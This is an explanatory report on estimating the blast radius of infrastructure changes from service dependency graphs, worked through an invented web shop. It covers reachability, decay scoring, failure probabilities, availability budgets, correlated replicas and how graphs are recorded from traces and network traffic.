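# Estimating the Blast Radius of a Change from Service Dependency Graphs

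## What a blast radius is and how a dependency graph describes it

The blast radius of a change to a computer system is the set of components and users that the change harms, directly or indirectly. Engineers try to estimate it before they delete, replace or reconfigure something that other parts of the system may rely on. They usually do this using a dependency graph, a map of which components need which others. The example of an invented web shop shows how this works and where it can go wrong.

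Someone proposes to delete the DNS record auth.example.com, which the shop's Login service looks up. Checkout and Account call Login. Storefront calls Checkout but keeps working when Checkout fails. A monthly Billing job also looks up the record, but no recent trace shows the lookup.

### Services, records, certificates and traces

A service is a program that runs continuously and answers requests from other programs over a network. A large website consists of many services, often each maintained by a different team, so someone who changes one may never have seen the code of the others.

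A DNS record is an entry in the Domain Name System, the internet's shared directory, and typically maps a name to a numerical address. Before a program can send a request to auth.example.com, it has to look up the address in that name's record. If the record is gone, the program can't find where to send the request.

A TLS certificate is a signed file that a server uses to prove it is entitled to the name a client asked for. If the certificate has expired or lists the wrong name, a client that validates it properly refuses to connect, so replacing a certificate incorrectly can do much the same damage as deleting a record.

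A trace is the record of one request as it passes from service to service. When a customer pays, the trace might show Storefront calling Checkout and Checkout calling Login, with the time each step took. A trace contains only calls that happened while the recording was on, so Billing is missing.

Any of these things can be a dependency, meaning a component that another component, called the dependent, needs in order to work. Login is a dependent of the DNS record and a dependency of Checkout. *Multi-Region fundamental 3*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, lists certificates, keys, secrets and network connections among a system's dependencies, along with the services it calls.

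### Reading the arrows

In a dependency graph an arrow runs from each dependent to what it needs. The shop has five:

| Dependent | What it needs | Hard or soft | In the recorded graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | auth.example.com | Hard | Yes |
| Checkout | Login | Hard | Yes |
| Account | Login | Hard | Yes |
| Storefront | Checkout | Soft | Yes |
| Billing | auth.example.com | Hard | No |

Harm spreads in the opposite direction to the arrows. To see what the deletion might affect, an engineer starts at the record, follows every arrow that ends there back to the component it came from, and repeats the process from each of those components. The direct effect of the change is what it does to the changed item and its immediate dependents. Here, the record disappears, and Login and Billing can no longer find what they look up. The indirect effect is what then happens to the components that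 depend on Login and Billing. Checkout and Account stop working even though they never use the record themselves.

The more familiar words for these directions, "upstream" and "downstream", are ambiguous because authors use them in opposite senses. Grafana's *Explore service dependencies and impact*, the manual for a monitoring product, draws its arrows from caller to called service and labels the callers "upstream". Envoy's *Terminology*, which documents a program that relays requests between services, labels the caller "downstream" and describes some of its own definitions as "slightly contentious". An instruction to check all upstream services before deleting the record would therefore send a Grafana user to Checkout, the caller, and an Envoy user to the services being called. AWS's *Availability* also uses "dependent system" for a system that another system depends on, but in this report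 a dependent is always the component that needs something.

The third column of the table matters as much as the arrows. A service stops working when it loses a hard dependency, but it can tolerate losing a soft one. In examples from The Coder Cafe, a programming newsletter, a video site still plays videos without its recommendation service, while a site that requires a login is unusable when authentication is down. Hard dependencies lower the availability a system can achieve. By the arithmetic in AWS's availability guide, a system designed for 99.99% availability, with hard dependencies on two independent systems that are also 99.99% available, can achieve about 99.97%.

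Whether a dependency is hard or soft is partly a design decision. AWS's *Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* advises engineers to let a component keep working with slightly old data, substitute data or no data when something it needs has failed. Storefront might do this by showing its products with the "buy" button greyed out. The graph alone does not show whether such a fallback exists, so a person generally has to label the dependency. AWS's *Classifying dependencies as hard or soft* describes a procedure in which software discovers the dependencies and the user then marks each one. It gives an authentication service as one example of a hard dependency. The label records how someone expects a program to behave during a failure, so it may be wrong from the start or become outdated when a new release changes that behavior.

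A hidden dependency is a real dependency that is missing from the recorded graph, such as Billing's need for the DNS record. An engineer who correctly follows the recorded arrows will still not reach Billing.

The shop is invented, but real outages follow the same pattern. In December 2020, a fault in Google's automated quota system left its central identity service short of capacity, and many Google services failed for about 50 minutes. DSHR's Blog's *Blast Radius* (2021) highlights the failure of services that don't require users to log in, such as the one that supplies fonts to web pages. These services failed because they relied on internal services to which they had to authenticate. Someone who listed only the products with a login screen would have missed them.

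### Where the two ideas come from

Software engineers were asking what a change would disturb long before cloud services existed. *Impact Analysis*, a survey chapter by Jönsson and Lindvall, traces the literature to a 1972 paper by Haney, who gave every pair of modules in a program a probability that a change in one would force a change in the other. The chapter credits the idea of a "ripple effect" to Yau and Collofello in 1980, but Arnold and Bohner quote a definition from 1974 in their 1993 conference paper, which has the same main title as the chapter. They also complained that the field had no agreed definition of impact analysis.

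Arnold and Bohner supplied a definition three years later in *Software Change Impact Analysis* (1996), which gathered the scattered research into one volume. In their definition, which Jönsson and Lindvall reproduce, impact analysis is either "identifying the potential consequences, including side effects and ripple effects, of a change" or estimating what people must modify to make the change, in both cases before anyone makes it. Side effects are unintended behaviour that the modification introduces. Ripple effects follow from the way the system's parts connect. Jönsson and Lindvall regard ripple effects as unavoidable, so the analyst can only find them and allow for them.

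A programmer who renames a function wants to know which other files to edit, but engineers who run live systems care mostly about the consequences of a change. If the DNS record is removed, they worry that Checkout will break even though nobody plans to edit it. For the shop, change-impact analysis therefore means identifying the possible consequences of a change before making it.

The older field also offers a useful way to judge estimates. Arnold and Bohner distinguish the starting impact set (what the analyst first thinks the change will touch), the estimated impact set (the starting set plus whatever the method adds by following relationships) and the actual impact set (what needed modification). A good estimate contains the actual set and little else. An estimate that covers the entire system is nearly worthless unless the change really does reach everything, and they suggested, as a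 rough starting target, that no more than 5% of analyses should produce an estimate that broad. People relying on their own judgement tend to underestimate instead. Jönsson and Lindvall cite a study of an industrial project in the late 1990s in which practitioners underestimated the amount of change by a factor of three. The study covered only one project and counted changes to software, whereas an operations team would count failures.

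The term "blast radius" comes from explosives. It entered operations through work on designing systems so that failures stay small, rather than on estimating the effects of a change. It was in use at Amazon by March 2016, when Werner Vogels, the company's chief technology officer, wrote in All Things Distributed's *10 Lessons from 10 Years of Amazon Web Services* (2016) that managing the blast radius of a failure was a fundamental skill. Amazon's engineers applied the idea to both hardware and software. They put a small backup power supply in each rack, because the failure of a shared roomful of batteries would have taken down many racks at once. Physalia, a configuration database that The Morning Paper's *Millions of tiny databases* (2020) describes, has many cells that each serve a few clients, so losing one cell leaves nearly all clients unaffected.

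Engineers who deliberately cause failures in experiments also adopted the phrase. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter in a book on such experiments, describes tests meant for a small percentage of users that cascaded to more of them and needed an emergency stop. The definition given by Ingo Averdunk of IBM includes both system failures and bad configuration changes as possible causes. Under that definition, the operations term and the software-engineering term mean about the same thing.

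### What could be affected, what will fail, what users will notice

Definitions still differ on whether to consider the worst case. Slides by Kang (2025) and colleagues for Amazon Web Services quote a definition of blast radius as the maximum impact that a failure might have. Averdunk defines it as the extent of the impact. Other slides, from a reliability conference run by USENIX (2024), measure it for each service, in tenants (the customers who share a system) or in resources. The older literature varies in the same way. The 1996 definition covers potential consequences, while another from the same year, credited to Arnold and quoted by CM Crossroads, covers what "will be affected". An estimate that is correct under one definition can therefore be wrong under another.

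A graph most readily answers the question *what could be affected?* Every component with a path of arrows leading to the record could be. These are Login, Checkout, Account and Storefront in the recorded graph, plus Billing in the true one. Together they form a list of things to check. Arnold and Bohner's 1993 paper similarly treats an "impact" as a part that deserves inspection.

Login, Checkout and Account will fail, as will Billing when it next runs, but Storefront will not. To predict this correctly, the engineer needs to know which dependencies are hard, what fallbacks exist and whether they work, and when each component will next need the unavailable dependency.

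Users will notice some of these failures more than others. Shoppers can browse but cannot pay, and account holders cannot see their orders. Nobody will notice the Billing failure until invoices fail to go out, perhaps weeks after the deletion, when few people will think to check for a missing DNS record. One measure of availability in AWS's guide is the share of valid requests that succeed. By that measure, Storefront may look healthy throughout because its pages load, even though the shop is selling nothing. A soft dependency protects the component but not necessarily the business.

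Mixing up the questions distorts any judgement of a prediction's quality. The usual scores are precision, the share of predicted failures that happen; recall, the share of actual failures that were predicted; and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, or 2PR/(P + R). Suppose an engineer predicts that all four components the recorded graph reaches will fail. Three of them do, so precision is 3/4. Billing, which was not in the prediction, also fails, so recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.75. If the engineer marks Storefront's dependency as soft and drops Storefront from the prediction, precision rises to 1 and F1 to about 0.86. Recall stays at 3/4 because Billing's dependency was never recorded, and labelling the recorded dependencies doesn't reveal missing ones.

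The date of the check matters too. Score the improved prediction a day after the deletion, before Billing has run, and it looks perfect.

### What goes into a graph

Engineers build dependency graphs from five main sources:

- A service catalogue is a list in which teams write down their services, the owners and what each service needs, and it is as accurate as the last person to edit it.
- Configuration files name the hosts, databases and certificates that a program is to use, so a plain text search for auth.example.com might well turn up Billing.
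- Source code contains the calls themselves, including those that run once a month, though it may not contain a name that the program assembles or fetches while running.
- Network traffic shows which machines exchange data, whether or not anybody documented the connection.
- Traces connect those exchanges to individual requests, and software can merge many traces into one graph.

Grafana builds its graph from observed calls, which keeps it "always up to date based on actual traffic", according to its manual. This is an advantage over a hand-drawn diagram, but a current graph can still omit an important dependency. For example, the Billing job does not appear in the past two weeks of traffic, so a graph built from that traffic leaves out its dependencies. Combining sources helps, but it can also add outdated dependencies, since a configuration file may name a host that no program has contacted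 for years. Each outdated dependency adds a false alarm to the list of things to check.

### How anyone could tell whether the predictions are right

Theory can establish which components a failure can reach if the graph is correct, and how much computation it takes to find them, but it cannot establish whether the graph is correct. Recorded traffic from large companies can show what real graphs look like and how they change from day to day, which gives some idea of how much a short recording leaves out. Researchers who measure the internet from outside can count how many websites rely on the same DNS provider or certificate issuer, but they cannot see a company's own Login service or Billing job.

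Live tests come closest to checking a prediction. In fault injection, engineers cause a failure on purpose and can compare what else fails with what they expected from the graph, but they can only test failures they are willing to cause. Incident reports cover failures too harmful to cause on purpose, and can show exactly which indirect effect people overlooked. However, they are a skewed sample, because people rarely publish a report on a deletion that went as planned. Experiments with AI models can measure how accurate predictions are. Researchers give a model a description of a system and a proposed change, then score its answer against known damage. A high score on a test system with a complete, tidy description would be weak evidence that the model could predict damage at a company with hidden dependencies.

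These kinds of evidence also bear on a newer problem, reviewing changes proposed by AI agents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as commands to a cloud provider. Before a risky step, it may have to send an approval request, a message in which an agent or an engineer asks a person to permit a proposed change. The request "delete the DNS record auth.example.com" describes the change accurately but does not mention Login, Checkout, Account or Billing. Product documentation can show what such requests contain today. Whether a reviewer should trust a longer request that also lists indirect effects depends on how often such lists are correct.

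## Theory: calculating what a change can reach

An engineer can use the shop's recorded graph to list the components that deleting auth.example.com could reach, rank them by distance, or estimate how likely each is to fail. The list requires only the graph's arrows. Ranking also requires a rule for how harm weakens as it passes from one component to the next, and estimating probabilities requires facts about each dependency that the arrows don't include.

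### Reachability

A program can search backwards from the record by keeping a list of what it has found and a queue of components whose dependents it hasn't looked up yet. It stops when the queue is empty.

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, a paper on predicting what a code change will break, write the same search as a definition:

R(G, a) = {u : u has a dependency path to tgt(a)}

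Here G is the graph, a is the change and tgt(a) is whatever the change modifies. Each arrow in G has a type, and the search follows only the types along which breakage can spread. For instance, a service that reads from an event stream counts as a dependent of the stream, but a service that publishes to it does not.

For the shop, the search returns Login, Checkout, Account and Storefront. This is the prediction that scored 0.75 on precision, recall and F1; it wrongly included Storefront and missed Billing.

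The search is guaranteed to list every component that the change can cause to fail, provided that the graph contains every dependency and harm travels only from a component to its dependents. Billing breaks the first condition. The second can fail too, because a dependent can overload a component it depends on with requests. If Checkout retries every failed request, a search that only follows arrows backwards will not find the services Checkout overloads. Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only recall, so the list may still include many components that can cope, such as Storefront.

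Cycles are easy to handle if the program skips any component already on its list. If Login starts fetching display names from Account while Account still calls Login, a program without this check would loop between the two forever. With the check, it looks up each component and reads each arrow at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. If both dependencies are hard, the failure of either service takes down both, so the pair can be treated as a single component when predicting failures.

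Recovering from such a failure is harder, since neither service can start without the other. *Thinking about Availability in Large Service Infrastructures* (Mogul, Isaacs and Welch, 2017), which draws on work at Google, reports that large organisations tend to create cycles by accident, partly because developers often understand the graph only locally and informally. *Evaluating the Risk of Changes in a Microservices Architecture* (Collina, Maraschi and Pirini, 2023) avoids the problem by using the paths of recorded requests. Even a request that went round a loop must have ended, so its path is finite.

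An engineer can also stop the search after a fixed number of steps, which saves time and keeps the list short. With a limit of one step, the shop's list contains only Login, and F1 falls to 0.4. With a limit of two, it contains Login, Checkout and Account, and F1 rises to about 0.86. The two-step limit helps only because it removes Storefront, which is both the one false alarm and the most distant component. If Storefront hung whenever Checkout failed, the same limit would leave out a real failure. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Calculus of Service Availability* that a critical dependency, their term for a hard one, can bring down a whole service no matter how deep it sits, so damage can spread past the limit.

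### Scores that fade with distance

An engineer with two hundred names to check would like to know where to start. Closeness is a reasonable guide, because every extra step gives some fallback another chance to absorb the failure. Seedat (2026), in *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts*, proposes a score based on this idea:

p = γ·eM + γ²·eM² + … + γᴷ·eMᴷ

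The vector e marks the changed item, with a 1 for the record and a 0 for everything else. M is a matrix with a row and a column for each component, and the row for Login has a nonzero entry for every component that depends on it. Multiplying by M moves the impact one step, from a component to its dependents, so eM² gives the impact two steps away. The decay factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the score at each step, and K is the maximum number of steps. Seedat also row-normalises M, dividing each row by its total so that the entries add up to 1. Login has two dependents, so each gets half.

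With γ = 0.5, the recorded graph gives these scores:

- Login: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Checkout and Account: 0.5² × ½ = 0.125 each
- Storefront: 0.5³ × ½ × 1 = 0.0625

The scores rank the components sensibly, but they are not probabilities. Login is certain to fail once the record is gone, yet it scores 0.5 because that is the value chosen for γ. With γ = 0.8, it would score 0.8 in the same shop. Seedat then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. If that means dividing by the largest score, the top component gets a 1 even when the change is harmless.

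A decaying score could be a probability in one special case, where every dependency passes on a failure with the same probability γ, independently of the others, and only one path leads to each component. A component two steps away would then fail with probability γ², which for Checkout is 0.25. Row-normalising halves this figure because Login has another dependent, even though that dependent doesn't affect whether Checkout can work without Login.

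The division makes sense in PageRank, the method for ranking web pages that Seedat cites as an inspiration. A visitor leaving a page follows only one link, so adding links makes each one less likely to be followed. But a failure isn't divided among dependents. When Login goes down, Checkout and Account both lose it completely. If fifty more services called Login, Checkout's score would drop from 0.125 to less than 0.005, even though Checkout would be in just as much danger as before.

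Adding up the scores doesn't help. With γ = 0.5, each step adds at most half as much as the one before, so the total can never exceed 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. A record with one direct dependent and a record with a thousand both total 0.5 if the harm goes no further. This is a serious defect in a measure of blast radius, and it is worst for the most important services, whose many dependents get the smallest scores. *The Dependency Black Hole* (2026), a case study, describes a small set of such services, on which an outsized share of the others depend, directly or through intermediaries.

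One fix is to score each component by γ raised to its shortest distance from the change. Checkout and Account then get 0.25 and Storefront 0.125, however many neighbours they have. This also avoids overcounting in cycles. If Login and Account depend on each other, the matrix formula adds to Login's score each time the impact goes around the cycle, even though Login can fail only once in an outage. Its score therefore climbs from 0.5 towards 0.571 as K grows.

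Rows that add up to 1 are appropriate for diagnosis. *eIRWR* (2026) finds the root cause of an outage using rows that divide each service's traffic among the services it calls. Engineers who already know that Checkout is failing want to know which of its dependencies to suspect, so dividing suspicion among them is reasonable.

Traffic can also be used to rank the effects of a change. Collina and colleagues note that the formula they use simplifies so that each operation on a path contributes its share of all recorded requests, which ranks busy paths high. An operation that no recorded request used has a risk of zero "by definition", so Billing's lookup would score zero until the job next ran. They tried the formula on an invented system with random request counts, which shows how it behaves but not whether it predicts damage.

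Seedat's own test used a small payment system built for the purpose. The system had 13 artifacts (requirements, configuration values, services and tests), 14 arrows and five proposed changes, each with a list of the artifacts it should affect. The test also included a second method, which flags artifacts whose text resembles that of the changed artifact, and an equal blend of the two methods.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
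|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows only | 0.927 | 0.786 | 0.849 |
| Text similarity only | 0.417 | 0.873 | 0.529 |
| Equal blend | 0.450 | 1.000 | 0.589 |

The blend found every affected artifact but also raised a great many false alarms. Following the arrows did best overall. Its misses included helper functions that the changed code calls, which the answer key counted as affected even though a change travels from a function to its callers. Seedat describes the numbers as illustrative and gives good reasons for caution: the system is synthetic and tiny, the answer key may reflect its author's assumptions, and almost every true effect in such a small graph lies along an arrow.

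Another reason the table doesn't support decay scoring is that the test counted an artifact as predicted if its score was above zero, which is true of every artifact within K steps. The arrows-only row therefore measures plain reachability and would be the same with any decay factor. It is still unknown whether the scores put real failures near the top of a long list.

### Probabilities

Suppose that deleting the record makes Login fail for certain. Checkout fails with probability 0.9 when Login does, because it sometimes manages with a saved copy of a customer's session. Storefront fails with probability 0.2 when Checkout does. If harm can reach Storefront only through Checkout, its risk is 1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Giving Account the same 0.9 as Checkout completes the comparison:

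| Component | Reachable? | Decay score | Probability | Actually fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Checkout | Yes | 0.125 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Account | Yes | 0.125 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Storefront | Yes | 0.0625 | 0.18 | No |
| Billing | No | 0 | 0 | Yes, at its next run |

The probabilities are much more useful than the scores if someone can justify the 0.9 and the 0.2. They don't help with Billing, because nobody assigns a probability to an unknown dependency.

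Adding the probabilities gives 2.98, the expected number of failures among the recorded components, whether or not those failures are linked. Links do affect the chance that two particular components fail together. For Checkout and Account, that chance is 0.81 if their fallbacks work independently, but 0.9 if both rely on the same store of saved sessions. Links also matter when two paths lead to the same component. If Storefront also called Account, and that route carried its own 0.18 risk, Storefront's total risk could be anything from 0.18 to 0.36, depending on how often the two routes fail together.

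A calculation can also combine probability with the importance of each service. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) does this for stolen credentials. It gives each service a weight, adds up the weights of all the services an intruder could reach with the credential, and multiplies the total by the probability of the theft. For the shop, the weights might be sales lost per hour, which would put Checkout far above Account.

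Exact calculation takes much more computation when many paths overlap. In the worst case, it requires checking every combination of working and failed components, and each extra component doubles the number of combinations. Twelve components have 4,096 combinations, and forty have about a trillion. Researchers therefore often simulate random failures and count the results.

Krasnovsky and Zorkin (2025), in *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation*, did this for a test application that imitates a social network. They built its graph from traces and simulated the loss of 30% of its containers, the isolated packages that run copies of the services. A request counted as successful if every service it required was alive and reachable through live services. Over 4.5 million random draws, the model predicted that 16.1% of requests would succeed. When they killed real containers, 18.6% did. They then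 gave five of the services three copies each, and the predicted and measured success rates were both 30.5%.

The match is close, but it compares averages over random failures, where mistakes about individual components can cancel out. The researchers also specified which services each kind of request required, so the model included more information than the dependency arrows alone. Because they chose the containers at random, the experiment did not test failures that share a cause. They acknowledge this limitation and add that a missing arrow would make the system look more resilient than it is.

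### Availability and the extra 9

Engineers use the same multiplication to calculate how reliable a service can be over a year. Treynor and colleagues define availability as MTTF/(MTTF + MTTR), where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR is the mean time to repair. Most Google services aim for 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of outages a year (0.01% of 525,600 minutes).

In one worked example, a service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for 53 minutes a year. It has five independent hard dependencies, each available 99.999% of the time. Together, their outages take up 0.005% of the year, or 26 minutes, which leaves 27 minutes for the service's own faults. If each dependency were only 99.99% available, their outages would take up 263 minutes, five times the allowance. This is the reason for Google's "rule of the extra 9", which is that a hard dependency should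 offer one more 9 of availability than the service that needs it.

The correct method counts every distinct hard dependency once, whatever its depth and however many paths lead to it, so the rule does not require an additional 9 at each level down. Suppose Storefront needs both Checkout and Account, both of those need Login, and Login is available 99.9% of the time while nothing else fails on its own. Storefront is then available 99.9% of the time, because a single Login failure takes down Checkout and Account at once. Multiplying Checkout's 99.9% by Account's 99.9% gives 99.8%, which is wrong because it counts Login's failures twice.

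The same example shows how much more repair time engineers have when failures are kept small. The service expects four outages a year. One is total, and the other three each hit one of five isolated sections, so each of those counts as a fifth of an outage. Together, the four are equivalent to 1.6 total outages, which gives engineers 27/1.6, or about 17 minutes, to detect and repair each outage. If all four were total, they would have less than seven minutes for each.

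AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that multiplying availabilities this way gives only a rough order of magnitude. The inputs are estimates, and dependencies often do better than their owners promise. Availability also describes a typical year, which is a more basic problem for change-impact analysis. Lookups of a DNS record may have succeeded 99.999% of the time last year, but they will all fail after somebody deletes it. The arithmetic helps an engineer decide which dependencies are too weak to rely on, but not predict what a deletion will break.

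### Copies that fail together

Running several copies of a service is the usual protection against failure, but it is also the case where multiplying failure probabilities is most inaccurate. Suppose the shop runs two copies of Login, each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of the time.

If both copies use the same certificate, and problems with it cause a tenth of each copy's downtime, the certificate takes both down together 0.1% of the time. Coincidental failures raise the total to about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent copies. If the certificate causes half of each copy's downtime, the total is about fifty times the independent figure. If it causes all the downtime, the second copy adds no protection.

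Treynor and colleagues give the example of three copies of some data, each available 99.9% of the time. If the copies failed independently, at least one would be available 99.9999999% of the time. In the real world, they write, "the correlation is never zero", so the actual figure is far lower, though still much better than 99.9%. Two different systems in nearby locations may be safer than the same system in two distant ones, because distance doesn't guarantee independent failures.

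The error is larger still for a proposed change, because the change can be the shared cause. If an engineer installs a faulty certificate on both copies of Login, the chance that both fail is close to 1, regardless of how often they failed over the past year. Mogul and colleagues warn that sending one configuration change to all copies at once creates this kind of correlation, and they recommend a gradual rollout.

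They also note that simple multiplication can be too pessimistic, since designers often build services to hide failures in their dependencies. Their example is Google's Bandwidth Enforcer, which limits how much traffic each machine may send and relies on another service for a current model of the network. If that service fails, Bandwidth Enforcer can keep working from a recent copy of the model, acting more cautiously as the copy ages.

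Calculations that assume independence can still be useful for comparing designs. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Procrustes-Bering-Sheaft*, uses the formula 1 − fʳ for the chance that at least one of r copies is working when each fails with probability f. In the example, a request needs a recommendation service with two copies and a product catalogue with one. With f = 0.05 and a small allowance for broken connections, the request succeeds 93.3% of the time. A third copy of the recommendation service raises this to only 93.6%, while a second copy of the catalogue raises it to 98.0%. The failure rates are assumptions, and a certificate shared by the two catalogue copies would reduce the gain, but the comparison still shows that a third copy of the recommendation service adds little.

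### Two shops with the same graph

A second shop could have the same recorded graph as the first, arrow for arrow, but behave differently. Its Storefront waits for Checkout instead of greying out the "buy" button, so it hangs when Checkout fails. Its Billing job uses a fixed numerical address and never looks up the record. Deleting the record breaks Login, Checkout and Account in both shops, but it also breaks Billing in the first and Storefront in the second. Reachability is exactly right about the second shop and wrong about the first. Any method whose only inputs are the graph and the change would be wrong about at least one of the shops, because it would have to give the same answer for both.

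Krasnovsky observed a version of this problem in real software. A web page's Frontend requests suggestions from a Recommendation service, which gets product identifiers from a Catalog service. Frontend then gets the product details directly from Catalog. When Krasnovsky cut the connection from Frontend to Catalog, the two were still connected through Recommendation, so a check of whether the request could reach every service it needed predicted success. The real requests failed because the path through Recommendation could not replace the direct call. Cutting the connection from Recommendation to Catalog led to the same wrong prediction.

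Predictions from reachability alone were wrong in two of the six test conditions, and adding a list of the calls that must succeed made all six correct. The experiment covered only one kind of request, tried twice in each condition, and someone had to know which calls were essential. It still shows that the graph's arrows don't indicate whether a second path can replace the first or is also required.

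Su and colleagues state the general limit formally, as Remark 1 in their paper. Let B be the set of components that a change breaks. Let f be any prediction calculated only from the recorded graph G and the change a, with a number between 0 and 1 for each component. To find the error, take the difference between each number and the outcome (1 if the component broke, 0 if it didn't), square it, and add up the squares. Then:

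E[error of f] ≥ E[Var(B | G, a)]

The left side is the average error. The right side is the average amount by which outcomes vary among systems that have the same recorded graph and undergo the same change, summed over the components. No method restricted to these inputs can have a lower average error than this, including an AI model trained on any number of examples. The best such a method can do is report how often each component breaks in systems with the same recorded graph and the same change.

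In an invented example, a large group of shops has the same recorded graph. Deleting the record always breaks Login, Checkout and Account. It also breaks Storefront in 20% of the shops and Billing in 30%. An outcome with probability q has variance q(1 − q), so the floor is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.37. Reachability predicts 1 for Storefront, which is wrong in 80% of shops, and 0 for Billing, which is wrong in 30%, so its average error is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.10. A method that had learned the right frequencies would predict 0.2 and 0.3, which would reduce the error to 0.37. Experience with similar shops can therefore remove about two-thirds of reachability's error, but removing any of the rest requires knowing more about the particular shop.

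The remark rests on the standard result that the average is always the best single guess under squared error. The floor depends on the systems and would be zero if every dependency were hard and every graph complete. Because the floor applies to squared error, it doesn't translate directly into a maximum F1.

Su and colleagues give two reasons why the floor is above zero in their test systems. Dependents differ in whether they tolerate a given change, and the recorded graph omits some dependencies. Among the components that broke, 34.8% could be reached only through an omitted arrow. The researchers generated the systems and chose the omission rates to imitate the failings of software that extracts graphs from code. For example, they left out 60% of the arrows for reads of shared data and 35% of those for calls between services. The 34.8% figure should therefore not be taken as an estimate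 for real companies.

The rules for what breaks also depend on details that an arrow in the dependency graph doesn't show. Under these rules, renaming a field in a service's replies breaks only the callers that read that field, and shortening a timeout breaks callers that themselves call at least two other services.

Extra information lowers the floor only if it distinguishes systems that look the same on the graph. In the invented group of shops, finding out whether this Storefront has a working fallback removes its 0.16 and leaves 0.21. If the engineer has only a "soft" or "hard" label, and such labels are right nine times in ten, 0.09 of the 0.16 remains. Searching the configuration files and finding that Billing does look up the record removes the other 0.21. *eIRWR* adds to its graph a probability that each service will contain a failure, which helps in the same way as a label, to the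 extent that someone has measured it for that service.

To remove the floor for every possible change, an engineer would need to know all the real dependencies, which part of each item its dependents use, and whether a dependent needs all of its dependencies or just one of several. The engineer would also need to know how each program behaves when something is missing, and the state of the system at the time, including which saved copies exist and when each job will next run. Chance events, such as the exact timing of two requests, might still cause a little variation.

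Su and colleagues suggest using earlier test results as one source of such information, because a test shows what the programs did without anyone having to explain why. Deleting the record in a faithful copy of the shop would immediately show that Storefront keeps working, but it would reveal Billing's dependency only if someone also ran the monthly job.

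## Observation: dependency graphs recorded from running systems

The calculations for the shop all started from an existing graph. With thousands of services, nobody can draw such a graph by hand and keep it current, so engineers build it from recordings of what the services do while they run. An arrow in the resulting graph is good evidence that one component calls another, but it is harder to find out how many arrows are missing.

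### From one request to a graph

Google built a tracing system, Dapper, because a single web search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer investigating a slow search might not know which services had taken part. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, explain how it follows a request:

1. The first service to handle the request gives it a trace identifier, a 64-bit number that is almost certainly unique.
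2. When a service calls another, it sends the trace identifier along with the call, plus the identifier of its own piece of work.
3. Each service writes a record of its piece of work, known as a span, to a local file. The span contains its own identifier, its parent's identifier, a name, and the start and end times.
4. A program on each machine collects the spans and sends them to a central store, which groups them by trace identifier. The median delay is under 15 seconds.

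When a customer pays, the shop might record three spans with the same trace identifier:

| Span | Parent span | Service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Storefront |
| 2 | 1 | Checkout |
| 3 | 2 | Login |

*AID* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes how to turn spans into arrows. For each span, a program uses the parent field to find the parent span, then pairs the parent's service name with the child's. Span 3 has span 2 as its parent, which gives the pair (Checkout, Login). The program adds every pair to a set, so a million identical calls produce one arrow. A second trace, of someone viewing past orders, would add (Account, Login). The DNS server does not take part in tracing, so the arrow from Login to auth.example.com appears only if Login records its own lookup.

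One lost span can remove two arrows. Without span 2, the program can't detect that Storefront called Checkout or identify the service that called Login. Other traces of the same calls may supply the missing arrows.

Passing the identifier along inside a service is harder than sending it between services. Dapper stores it with the thread handling the request, so if that thread hands work to other threads, something has to copy the identifier across. Nearly all of Google's programs used the same few libraries for threads and for calls, so the engineers put the tracing code in those libraries, and most programmers didn't have to add any. Of the thousands of applications, 73 needed some manual help, and a very small number used other ways of communicating that Dapper didn't trace. Sigelman and colleagues could only estimate the coverage, because Dapper can't detect a process that produces no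 trace information.

Many companies now use OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework that does a similar job for programs that don't share Google's libraries. *Hunting for Risky Dependencies* (Klein and Klein, 2024) uses OpenTelemetry's Baggage feature to attach extra labels to a request as it travels between services.

### The calls that sampling drops

Tracing every request on a Google web search cluster raised average latency by 16.3%. Tracing one request in 1,024 had no measurable effect, and the first production version of Dapper used that rate everywhere. Sigelman and colleagues argue that this rate is enough for busy services, because a notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times.

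This is a good argument for finding slow requests, which was Dapper's main purpose, but a weaker one for estimating a blast radius. If the system records each occurrence of a call with probability s, the chance of recording at least one of n occurrences is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s = 1/1,024, a call must happen about 3,070 times to have a 95% chance of appearing in the graph. If Checkout calls Login 100 times a second, the call reaches that count in about half a minute. Billing looks up the DNS record 12 times a year, so that lookup has about a 1.2% chance of appearing in a year of traces.

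Google's engineers were already replacing the fixed rate with an adaptive one, which targets a set number of traces per unit of time. A service with little traffic can then trace every request, and Billing's lookup would appear on the day it ran. But if the shop kept traces for only two weeks, the minimum that Dapper's users wanted, Billing's arrow would be missing for about half of each month.

### Network traffic and source code

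Engineers can avoid changing the programs at all by watching the network. Bahl, Chandra and colleagues (2007), in *Towards Highly Reliable Enterprise Network Services Via Inference of Multi-level Dependencies*, present Sherlock, a Microsoft system that infers dependencies from timing. If a machine tends to contact service A just before service B, it probably needs A in order to use B. Sherlock estimates the strength of this dependency as:

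(accesses to B with an access to A in the previous 10 ms) / (all accesses to B)

It then compares the result with the rate expected from coincidence, which is 10 ms divided by the average time between accesses to A. Suppose a machine contacts a web server 1,000 times and sends a DNS query within the 10 ms before 60 of those contacts, which gives an estimate of 0.06. If the machine sends a DNS query every two seconds on average, coincidence would produce only 0.005, so Sherlock keeps the dependency. But if the machine contacts a busy proxy every 20 ms, coincidence would produce 0.5, and a real dependency on the proxy would be hard to distinguish from chance. Sherlock reduces such errors by pooling estimates from similar machines and discarding extreme values.

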